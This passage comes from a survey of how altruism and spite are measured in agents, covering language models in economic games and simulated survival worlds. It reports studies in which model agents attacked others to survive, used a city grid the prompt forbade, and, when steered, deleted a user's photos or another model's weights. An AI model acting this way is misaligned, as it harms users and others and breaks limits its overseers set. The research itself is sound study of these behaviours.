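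Raising the cost works best when researchers know what each action is worth to the agent. Often they don't, because a cook who washes up for a colleague might enjoy washing up. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer an agent's own reward and its weight on others together. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ is assumed to maximise

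$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is its own "intrinsic" reward and $\lambda_i$ is its weight on the average reward of the others. An agent with $\lambda = 0$ ignores the others, and one with $\lambda = 1$ values their average reward as much as its own. A negative $\lambda$ means that the agent values the others' losses. Such weights can turn up in people. In an experiment that *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports, a third of the people making choices had a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

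A small example shows why one group's behaviour can fit several pairs of values. A cook can pass a tomato to a partner or keep it, and passing it gains the partner 2 points. Let $v$ be the cook's own gain from passing plus $\lambda$ times the partner's gain, and suppose the cook passes with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$. An observer who sees the cook pass 73% of the time can work out that $v = 1$, but at least three kinds of cook would have that value:

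| Cook's own gain from passing | $\lambda$ | Passes to a partner who gains 2 | Passes to a partner who gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| −1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |

The cooks in the first and last rows behave identically with the first partner, although passing is mutual benefit for the first cook and altruism for the last. Their behavior differs with a second partner, who gains 4 points from a tomato. The first cook passes as often as before, while the others pass more often because they place weight on the partner's gain, which is now larger.

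In a real kitchen, the observer wouldn't know the partners' gains either, and would have to infer them from the partners' choices. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore need to observe every agent in two groups. With three cooks who work in pairs, three pairings can be enough. The two groups must also differ enough in how the other members' behaviour changes the consequences of the agent's actions, so a second partner who behaves exactly like the first doesn't help.

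Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if these conditions hold and the agents are in equilibrium, the agents' behaviour determines every $\lambda$ exactly. In equilibrium, each agent responds predictably, though with some randomness, to what the others do. The behaviour determines the intrinsic rewards only up to a constant, because adding 1 point to every outcome would not change anyone's choices.

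They tested this on random three-player games with 512 states, using four agents, which can form four different groups of three. Each agent's $\lambda$ lay between −5 and 5. Their best method first estimates how each group behaves, then searches for rewards that would make that behaviour close to optimal. Its squared error for $\lambda$, scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1, was 0.024 with data from all four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. If random guesses are drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, these correspond to typical errors of about 0.6 and 2.4.

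Using more groups didn't always reduce the error so much. A slower method, which assumed that the agents were in equilibrium, had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. That assumption was correct for the simulated agents but might not be for people. In four-player games, that method became less reliable, and the best method needed several groups to do well.

The other test took place in a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with three chefs working in pairs. One valued delivering soup, one valued cooking it, and one valued both. All were slightly antisocial, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. The error for $\lambda$ was 0.008 with all three pairs and 0.076 with one pair. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the method could return any value from −5 to 5. If random guessing again means a draw from that whole range, answering 0 every time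 would have given an error below 0.003.

For a better test, Villin and Dimitrakakis checked whether the inferred rewards were good enough to build a helpful partner. They replaced one chef with an AI agent that used those rewards and any value of $\lambda$ they chose. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner built from the true rewards, across the whole range of $\lambda$. When an earlier method inferred the rewards from one pair, raising the AI agent's intended altruism did not improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse, because the agent was acting on a mistaken estimate of what the chef valued.

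The simulated chefs fitted the model's assumptions, including that $\lambda$ is the same towards everyone, but real agents may favour some partners. Suppose passing a tomato has no effect on a cook's own reward, and the cook's $\lambda$ is 0.5 towards a partner who gains 2 points but 0.25 towards one who gains 4. Then $v$ is 1 for both partners, and the cook passes to each 73% of the time. The observer would conclude that the cook enjoys passing tomatoes and places no weight on anyone else.

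### The social value orientation slider

Psychologists usually measure a person's weight on others with simpler choices. Social value orientation is their term for how much someone values other people's outcomes relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test with six main items. In each, a person picks a point on a line between two ways of dividing money. If $\bar A_s$ is the average amount the person keeps and $\bar A_o$ is the average amount the other person gets, the score is an angle:

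$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}\right)$$

A person counts as an altruist if their angle is above 57.15°, as prosocial if it is from 22.45° to 57.15°, as an individualist if it is from −12.04° to 22.45°, and as competitive if it is below −12.04°. These names describe patterns of choice, not Hamilton's four kinds of action, so someone in the prosocial range can make choices that are altruistic in Hamilton's sense.

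The endpoints show which kinds of action each item can reveal. Amounts are in the order self, other, and the effects are those of choosing the first endpoint instead of the second:

| Item | First endpoint | Second endpoint | Effects | Label | Label if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 0/+70 | None | None |
| 2 | 100, 50 | 85, 15 | +15/+35 | Mutual benefit | Spite |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | −35/+15 | Altruism | Selfishness |
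| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | −35/+85 | Altruism | Selfishness |
| 5 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | −50/+50 | Altruism | Selfishness |
| 6 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | −15/+35 | Altruism | Selfishness |

The slider is best at distinguishing altruism from selfishness, because four items offer that choice at different costs to the chooser. To give the other person 1 point, the chooser gives up about 0.41 points in item 4, 0.43 in item 6, 1 in item 5 and 2.33 in item 3. Mao and colleagues also varied the cost, with the desert. Only item 2 offers mutual benefit, and choosing it reveals little about motive, since both a selfish and a generous person would do so.

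Spite also appears only in item 2, where a person must give up 15 points to reduce the other person's by 35. Someone willing to give up 5 points but not 15 would not appear spiteful. In the other items, harming the other person either leaves the chooser's own points unchanged or increases them. The slider therefore can't distinguish a person who wants to finish ahead from one who only wants the other to have as little as possible, since both would make the same six choices.

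The prices also limit how finely the angle can measure a weight. For someone who maximises their own payoff plus $w$ times the other's, the angles are:

| Weight $w$ | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.26° | Competitive |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82° | Individualist |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82° | Individualist |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.6° | Prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09° | Prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91° | Prosocial |
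| Above 2.33 | 61.39° | Altruist |

An agent with a weight of 0.4 would give up 1 point to give its partner 3, but on the slider it looks the same as an agent with a weight of 0.01. An agent with a weight of −0.4 would take 70 points from the other person in item 1 for no gain, and the slider would still classify it as an individualist.

An angle near 37° is also ambiguous, because a person who always chooses the most equal division scores 37.48°, almost the same as someone who gives the other person's payoff a weight between 0.43 and 1. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate a preference for equality from a preference for a larger total. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to preferring equality than a larger total.

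People's results on the slider are stable. When 46 people completed it twice, a week apart, 89% were in the same category both times. But the results only modestly predicted behaviour elsewhere. Among 100 people who completed the slider and then played a single prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in cooperation.

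### Whether the weight carries over to another setting

Researchers have used the slider both to assign language models a social value orientation and to measure one. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave model players an angle to act out in Port of Mars, a game about maintaining a shared habitat. Players with low angles were far more likely than those with high angles to ask for more resources than they offered.

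Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tried both uses with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. The measured angles depended on how they presented the test. Listing the same options in reverse order lowered the angle on average. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing for itself and as prosocial when predicting what a human participant would choose.

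Saponara and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's measured angle and when it chose to end the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns either to end the game and take 75% of a pot, or to pass and let it grow. The study tested only eight models, without step-by-step reasoning, and three did badly on a test of the game's rules, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

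Assigning an angle worked better. Saponara and colleagues gave each model a real person's six slider choices and the resulting angle, and told it to act accordingly. Higher angles generally made the models less likely to end the game. This shows that models can act out a preference that someone describes to them, but not that they have a similar preference without the description.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested more directly whether a weight carries over. The study gave three models 15 kinds of choice task, including some like the slider, and had them play three social dilemmas against a scripted partner. An agent might contribute little because it places little weight on its partner, or because it doesn't plan ahead, repeats its last move or makes mistakes, so the study estimated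 these tendencies together with the weights.

Without any instructions about what to value, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs in the choice tasks, but their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in all three dilemmas. To check that this difference mattered, Abels and colleagues used the weights from the choice tasks to predict play in the last round of each dilemma, when there were no later rounds to plan for. Every model earned more for itself in every dilemma than those weights predicted.

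One possible reason is that the prompts for the dilemmas stated the partner's fixed rule. The models may have treated a scripted partner differently from the recipients in the choice tasks, much as people can care less about fairness when they know they are playing a computer.

A model of behaviour fitted to one dilemma still had some success in predicting choices in the others, so the weights were informative. But to predict how an agent will treat its partners in a repeated game, it is better to infer the weight from similar games than from a questionnaire. The partners' payoffs are also an unreliable guide to the weight. In a dilemma about a shared resource, partners could earn a lot from AI models that placed almost no weight on them, because taking too much also reduced the models' own returns.

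A short instruction can also change how much weight a language model gives its partner's payoff. When Abels and colleagues told the models to value only their own payoff in the dilemmas, the partner's payoff received an average of 0.05 of the total weight, compared with 0.93 when the models were told to value only the partner's. A weight inferred under one prompt therefore may not hold for the same model under another.

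## Language models in games with stated payoffs

Many studies put language models in games whose prompts state what every choice pays. Subtracting the baseline's payoffs from those of the chosen action gives both effects exactly, so researchers need neither a learned value function nor a replay. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used six standard games of this kind:

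| Game | Choice and baseline | Effects | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Giving a partner half of 100 points, rather than nothing | −50/+50 | Altruism |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Giving a partner 100 points, which the game doubles, rather than keeping them | −100/+200 | Altruism |
| Public goods game | Putting 100 points in a pot that the game doubles and splits among four players, rather than keeping them | −50/+150 | Altruism |
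| Ultimatum game | Rejecting an offer of 10 points out of 100, so that neither player gets anything, rather than accepting it | −10/−90 | Spite |
| Second-party punishment | Paying 6 points to take 30 from a partner who did not share, rather than doing nothing | −6/−30 | Spite |
| Third-party punishment | Paying 6 points to take 30 from a player who took points from someone else, rather than doing nothing | −6/−30 | Spite |

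These labels apply to a single round. The prompts described "future interaction" as uncertain, so a model might have cooperated or punished to get better treatment later. If it did get better treatment, that benefit could change the label.

### Dividing money

An early study of this kind, *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023), dates from December 2022 and tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 generation. The payoffs were tokens, the units of text OpenAI charges for. The researchers promised to buy these tokens in order to use the model.

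They began with a control task that involved nobody else. The model could accept up to a stated number of tokens or, in another version, refuse up to that number. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took as many as it could in 92% of trials, and the other three did so in fewer than 20%. Mao and colleagues' orchard experiment lacked this kind of check on sensitivity to costs.

In the dictator game, text-davinci-003 typically shared about 30% of its tokens. It shared roughly a third with other OpenAI models, but 22% with the experimenter and 24% with a charity. The three weaker models most often shared a single token, however many they had. Johnson and Obradovich compared the favouritism towards other models to altruism among kin, but the prompts also differed in wording. In them, the experimenter promised to spend another model's share on using that model, and to keep the money from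 the human share.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared what 24 later models said about altruism with what they chose. The study had three parts:

- **Word associations:** The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every good word went with other-interest and every bad word with self-interest, they averaged 0.87.
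- **Forced choices:** In 17 scenarios with two options each, such as splitting $10 as $10/$0 or $5/$5, the models picked the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time. Individual models ranged from 48% to 85%.
- **Self-report:** On a questionnaire about their own altruism, they scored 77.5%.

Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism by about 12 percentage points, the difference between 77.5% and 65.6%. The first figure is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage, and the second is a share of choices, so they measure different things. A model can agree that people should often accept costs to help others without implying that it will do so in 77.5% of these scenarios.

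Comparing models with one another avoids this problem. Models with higher self-ratings tended to make more altruistic choices, but the correlation of 0.36 was not statistically significant. With only 24 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation between word associations and choices was weaker, at 0.22.

The forced choices are also weak evidence of what a model would give up, because the prompts asked it to advise a friend. A friend who follows the advice and donates $100 loses the money, while the model loses nothing. Andric acknowledges that recommending altruism to others is different from choosing it for oneself.

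Even when posed in the first person, a choice between keeping and giving away the same amount would show only whether a model valued the other person's payoff more than its own. Andric tried adding a balanced third option, but every model chose it every time.

### Reasoning models

Li and Shirado compared models that answer directly with models from the same companies that first reason step by step. Each played every game 100 times. The table shows how often the models cooperated or punished, first without reasoning and then with it:

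| Models | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: cooperated | Second-party: punished | Third-party: punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without reasoning, was an exception. With reasoning, its cooperation fell only from 100 to 96 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 99 to 93 in the public goods game. Reasoning was associated with less altruism in all four model families, but the size of the drop varied widely. The relationship between reasoning and punishment was mixed.

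Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into steps, and cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. In one five-step trial, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's prompt had not told the model to maximise its own points, so this aim came from the model's own list of steps.

A fixed weight on the partner's payoff does not explain how the reasoning models played. In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42% of its points on average, losing 1 point for each point its partner gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would have lost only half a point for each point its partner gained, yet it cooperated just 16% of the time. A dislike of inequality could explain the difference, because the partner starts with nothing in the dictator game and with 100 points in the prisoner's dilemma.

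### The last round

If a game has a known last round, cooperating in that round cannot be an investment. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0. Cooperating in the last round was therefore altruistic whether the partner cooperated (−2 points for the model and +3 for its partner, compared with defecting) or defected (−1 and +4).

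Across the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, which is consistent with its earlier cooperation being an investment in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have thought through the implications of the last round.

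Some models seem to ignore the end of a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game and found no drop in contributions when the prompt announced the final round. A model that ignores the end of a game may cooperate in the last round for the same reason as in the first.

A model's stated intentions are not a reliable substitute for these choices. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical models the result of a prisoner's dilemma round and let them apologise before choosing again. In 30 trials without any earlier history, one copy of Mistral Large 3 had cooperated and the other had defected. Both copies apologised and then defected in every trial.

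In another experiment, a model could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of its opponent's penalty points, which is altruistic if only the immediate payoffs count. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro compensated a cooperator it had defected against, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. The prompts described a repeated game, so a model may have compensated its opponent to improve its own later payoffs.

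### Paying to punish

In the second-party game, the model has 50 points and its partner has 200 when the model decides whether to punish. Punishing takes 6 points from the model and 30 from the partner, leaving them with 44 and 170. This is spite within the round, but the model may have reasons other than harming the partner, because punishing also narrows the gap and might persuade the partner to share next time.

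*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that rules out the second reason. The model sees one player divide 30 points with another, in splits from 15:15 to 20:10. It has 10 points of its own and can give up a set number of them, chosen at random between 0 and 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each of the 60 trials involves new players, so punishing cannot bring the model better treatment later. If the model must give up 5 points to punish a 20:10 split, the effects of punishing are −5/−20. If it must give up 0 points, the effects are 0/−20, which fits none of the four labels.

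The study compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. The models were also less sensitive to the price than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to the price more like people did.

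The jump is good evidence about motive. At a price of 5, punishing the divider has effects of −5/−15 after a 15:15 split and −5/−16 after a 16:14 split. An agent that simply wanted others to have less would treat these almost identically, whereas one that enforced equal division would punish only after the unequal split, as the models generally did. Their punishments were therefore spiteful in their effects, but the motive was probably to enforce fairness. Liu and colleagues call this "altruistic punishment" because the punisher pays to uphold a norm that benefits others, but the game's payoffs don't include that benefit.

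The models' choices depended on more than the payoffs. Asking a model to rate its emotions made it punish more, even though the costs stayed the same. In the main experiment, each model also played the part of a particular human participant, using that person's age, gender and psychological test scores. Some of the results may therefore reflect how models portray people.

### Two definitions of spite

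Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, define spite by motive. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. They worry that such an agent would find a destructive conflict less bad, because it would count the other side's losses as gains.

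An action can be spiteful under either definition without being spiteful under the other. The driver who unknowingly keeps another car waiting for a parking space acts spitefully in Hamilton's sense but not in this one. An agent that makes money by ruining a competitor, and does it because it enjoys the competitor's loss, is spiteful in this sense, but its action is selfish in Hamilton's table.

The difference matters most for punishment. Macé and colleagues do not count punishment as spite if the agent punishes only to deter future harm. If the agent values harming wrongdoers for its own sake, they call this vengefulness and treat it as a kind of spite. It would still be spite under their definition if it raised the agent's lifetime payoff, although Hamilton's table would then classify it as selfishness.

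By this definition, the models in Liu and colleagues' game might or might not be spiteful. They may have punished the unfair divider to harm it, or because punishment was their only way to make the result fairer. Researchers could test this by letting the model spend the same amount on topping up the smaller share instead. If a model still punished the divider, that would be better evidence of vengefulness.

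### Harming someone who has done nothing

A clearer test of spite would let a model give up some of its own payoff to harm someone who has wronged no one, in a game with no future rounds. Liu and colleagues' trials with equal splits come close, and the models mostly let the players who divided the points equally keep their share. But these trials were mixed in with unfair ones, and the word "punish" suggests that the option is meant for wrongdoers.

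Teo found some apparently unprovoked harm. In one version of his public goods game, a player who had seen the others' contributions could anonymously pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them. In the first round, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model punished generous players more, with punishment rising by 1.04 for each extra token a player had contributed. Nobody had yet punished anyone, so this was not retaliation.

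However, this is weak evidence of spite. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern in that round, and all the players had nine more rounds together. Teo suggests the models that punished generosity were reacting to the most conspicuous contributor.

Other evidence suggests that language models rarely cause unprovoked harm under normal conditions. *The Pain Axis* (2026) offered models a choice between harming someone and doing nothing. They chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights 0% of the time. The scenarios stated no loss to the model for causing harm, so a model that declined would be unlikely to cause the same harm at a loss to itself. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a representation of pain raised the rates to 75% for the photos and 58% for the weights, while pushing it in a random direction raised them to only 13% and 21%.

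Experiments with people provide a model for the missing test. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to £0.40 of their own money on reducing other people's bonuses, knowing that nobody would gain from it. The researchers wanted to know whether people would punish those who had relied on a language model, so the targets had arguably provoked them. A test of unprovoked spite would instead give two players 10 points each for no reason, let one of them act once, and keep that player's identity secret. The prompt would offer a single action against doing nothing:

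| Offer | Effects | What accepting would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 point to take 5 from the other player | −1/−5 | A wish to harm the other player or to finish ahead |
| Pay 2 points to take 1 from the other player | −2/−1 | A strong wish to harm, since the actor finishes behind |
| Pay 1 point for no effect | −1/0 | Disregard for points, or random choice |
| Pay 1 point to give the other player 5 | −1/+5 | A wish to help |

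The second offer separates two motives that the social value orientation slider cannot. The third controls for choices made without regard to the other player. Neutral labels in random order would reduce the influence of words such as "punish".

### Whether points are a cost to the model

The main objection to all these experiments is that a language model loses nothing when it gives points away. Nobody pays it, and the points do not affect the reward its developer trained it on. On this view, the true effect of its actions on itself is zero, so the actions described above as altruism or spite have no label. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that models may punish so rigidly because they have no real stakes.

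Evidence suggests that stated rewards do not motivate models as they would motivate people. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted about 94% of its other choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

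The judges did not know which outcome the prompt had promised. They preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. But the models could do better work when urged to. In 76.8% of comparisons, judges preferred work from a prompt that stressed the importance of doing well over work from one that did not.

Payment also makes little difference to how consistently models choose. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured how close models' choices came to maximising some stable goal. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score for choices involving risk by only 0.004.

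These games measure what a model chooses given the stated stakes, whether or not it wants the points. Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) defines an agent as having a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is affected or threatened. By this standard, points are a stake for some models, since text-davinci-003 usually took all the tokens it could in the control task, and o3-mini punished less when punishment cost more. The paper also distinguishes stakes that an experimenter puts into a prompt, as points in a game normally are, from those a model acquires in training.

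Zhou and Ackerman's results are consistent with this reply. They found that promised outcomes did not improve the models' work, but that the models chose between outcomes very consistently. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a model made a sacrifice, but we can still say that it chose the option with fewer points for itself. A careful description of that choice would be "altruism in stated points".

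Whether a payoff means anything to the model matters less when the payoff belongs to someone else. If a purchasing agent gives half its budget to a stranger, its user loses that money either way. A label such as "helping" then describes how the agent treats its user's interests, so a study should state whose payoff it counts as the actor's.

Researchers could also use costs that affect what the model can do. In *The Pain Axis*, a model chose between helping a user and keeping access to tools, and without any interference it helped 65% of the time. If the experimenters actually took the tools away, later tasks could be harder for the model.

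### Why training on human text changes the argument

The policy-gradient argument against costly help applies to agents whose training reward is the game's payoff. Language models start differently, by learning to predict human text. Their weights move in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the next piece of text. Unlike in the policy gradient, no advantage multiplies these terms, so each has a weight of 1, whatever the consequences of the behaviour that the text describes.

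Suppose the training text contains 100 similar stories in which someone finds $10, and in 60 of them the person gives half to a stranger. A model that predicts these stories well will have the character share the money in about 60% of its continuations of a similar new story. Sharing costs the character $5, but that cost doesn't affect how training updates the model. A model can learn revenge in the same way. Macé and colleagues warn that imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them could produce spiteful AI systems.

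Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, using human ratings or tasks with checkable answers. The policy-gradient argument does apply at this stage, but to the rating or test score rather than to game points. If raters prefer generous answers, training makes the model more likely to give away half its points, which is then altruism only when measured in game points.

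Li and Shirado suggest that this explains why models without reasoning cooperate so readily. They attribute the reasoning models' selfishness to techniques that researchers first developed partly for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This is speculative, and Claude's small drop in cooperation shows that step-by-step reasoning does not always make models selfish.

Differences between companies also suggest that training affects cooperation. In Affonso's study, which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it used reasoning. Models cooperated between 1.5% of the time (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6). Cooperation could also change quickly within one company, rising from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and falling among OpenAI's small models from 50.3% for GPT-4o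 Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. These comparisons do not show which part of the training was responsible.

If a developer trained a language model on thousands of one-shot dictator games, with its own points as the reward, the original argument would apply again and the model should learn to give less. None of the experiments above tested this, because the models' weights stayed fixed during play.

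## Language-model agents in simulated societies

When a prompt states every payoff, the effects of a choice are known in advance. In a simulated society, an attack or a gift changes what everyone can do next, so its effects depend on how other agents respond over many steps. Four studies from 2025 put language models in such societies, but none measured these effects by rerunning the world with a different action. They instead labelled actions or agents by the action's name, the agent's stated reasons, a second model's judgement, or the immediate change in reward.

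### Counting actions by name

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. The agents ran on eight language models and were placed on a 30-by-30 grid. Staying put used 1 unit of energy per step, moving used 2, and reproducing used 150, while a food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt listed these rules but gave the agents no goal.

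In a test of extreme scarcity, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials and that 83.3% means five of them.

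The command names "share" and "attack" describe the immediate effects well enough, but they miss other ways of helping or harming. In many trials, the two agents looked for food together until both died. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps, and one that moved every step only about 10. An agent that set off and persuaded the other to come along therefore shortened both lives, compared with staying put and saying nothing. Judged by its effects, this was spiteful, although the suggestion was friendly and neither agent could see far enough to know that there was no food.

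*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) also counted actions by name. Four copies of the same model each needed 12.5 units of power to survive 13 turns. In the hardest setting, each agent started with 10 units and a shared battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each took 2.5. An agent could draw up to 5 units from the battery at a time or transfer power to another agent. It could also take 10 units from a city grid, although the prompt forbade this because the grid powered hospitals and homes. The study tested 11 models, with ten runs per model in each setting.

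Mohammadi and Yavari counted every transfer as an altruistic act and every use of the grid as a transgression. In the hardest setting, eight of the 11 models made no transfers, and GPT-4o-mini, which made the most, averaged 1.6 per run. The models used the grid between 0.1 times per run (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 36 times per run (Gemini 2.0 Flash).

Whether a transfer is altruistic depends on what we count. In the easiest setting, every agent started with 30 units of power, far more than it needed. If one agent gives another 5 units, the giver loses 5 and the recipient gains 5, so the transfer is altruistic when measured in power. But it doesn't change how many turns either agent survives, so it isn't altruistic when measured in survival. Use of the grid raises a similar problem. Agents running on o4-mini used it about 27 times per run in the easiest setting, although none needed it to survive.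 The simulation also contained no hospitals or homes, so the harm to humans was only stated in the prompt.

The study's "greed index" divides all the power the group took by the 50 units that four agents need. In the hardest setting, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used the grid 36 times and drained the battery, which gives (360 + 10)/50 = 7.4. Because the index is a group total, it doesn't show which agents took power or which were harmed as a result. If nobody uses the grid, the index is 0.2 both when each agent draws 2.5 units from the battery and all four survive, and when two agents draw 5 each and the other two die. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.22, but only 45% of its agents survived.

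### An attack that could be selfish or spiteful

Some of Masumori and Ikegami's agents explained themselves before attacking. One reasoned that taking its neighbour's energy "may be the only way to survive", then sent the neighbour an apology and attacked.

That explanation doesn't determine the label. Suppose the attacker had 6 units of energy and the victim had 5, and that both would otherwise have stayed put, using 1 unit per step. We can measure the effects in steps survived:

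| What else happens | Attacker's steps with and without the attack | Victim's steps with and without the attack | Effects | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11, 6 | 0, 5 | +5/−5 | Selfishness |
| A third agent kills the attacker two steps later | 2, 6 | 0, 5 | −4/−5 | Spite |
| The victim would have found food worth 50 units and given the attacker 10 | 11, 16 | 0, 45 | −5/−45 | Spite |

In all three cases, the attacker immediately gains 5 units and gives the same reason, so we can distinguish selfishness from spite only by comparing its later energy with what it would have had without the attack. With two agents and no food, a successful attack was almost certainly selfish. But Masumori and Ikegami also ran a world with food and up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked there too, and those attacks could have been selfish or spiteful.

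### Moral types and a judge

In Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, the prompt assigned each agent a moral type. The study simulated a hunter-gatherer society that began with eight agents, two of each type:

- **Universal** agents care about everyone and never rob or fight.
- **Reciprocal** agents care about those who would care about them in return.
- **Kin-focused** agents care only about relatives.
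- **Selfish** agents have children but do nothing to help them.

Agents gain health points by gathering plants and hunting, and they can give these points to one another. Children inherit their parent's type. Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with GPT-5-mini and recorded which types were still alive at step 80, four times the maximum lifespan.

As a check, GPT-5 read what the agents did and inferred each one's type. It was right 89% of the time in the standard setting. This shows that the agents mostly followed their instructions, but it doesn't show how any particular action affected the actor or the recipient.

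Under the simulation's rules, an agent loses 1 health point when it robs another, and takes points from the victim if it succeeds. It also loses 1 point when it fights, but fighting can only injure the victim, so the immediate effects of a successful fight are always spiteful. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed one another because they saw each other as competitors. Suppose an agent loses 1 point killing a weakened rival, then eats plants worth 9 points that the rival would have eaten. The net effect on the killer is +8, so the killing was selfish. If another agent reaches the plants first, the effect on the killer is −1, so the killing was spiteful.

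The number of fights would also partly reflect the prompt, which instructed agents to start planning retaliation if a successful hunter had not shared the meat after three steps. The prompt stated, too, that fighting does twice as much damage as robbing but gains the attacker nothing.

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others. The second conclusion has mixed support. Universal agents survived in all four runs where agents couldn't see one another's types, but when agents had less time to talk, universal agents survived in two of four runs and reciprocal agents in three.

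Helping may have been mutually beneficial in the long run if it made a family line more likely to survive. But each line's survival also depended on the other types in its world, so these counts don't isolate the effect of helping. The classification also depends on the unit of measurement. A kin-focused parent that gives nearly all its health points to its child is altruistic in health points, but biologists might not call this altruism because they would count the child's survival towards the parent's own reproductive success.

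### Measuring the change in reward

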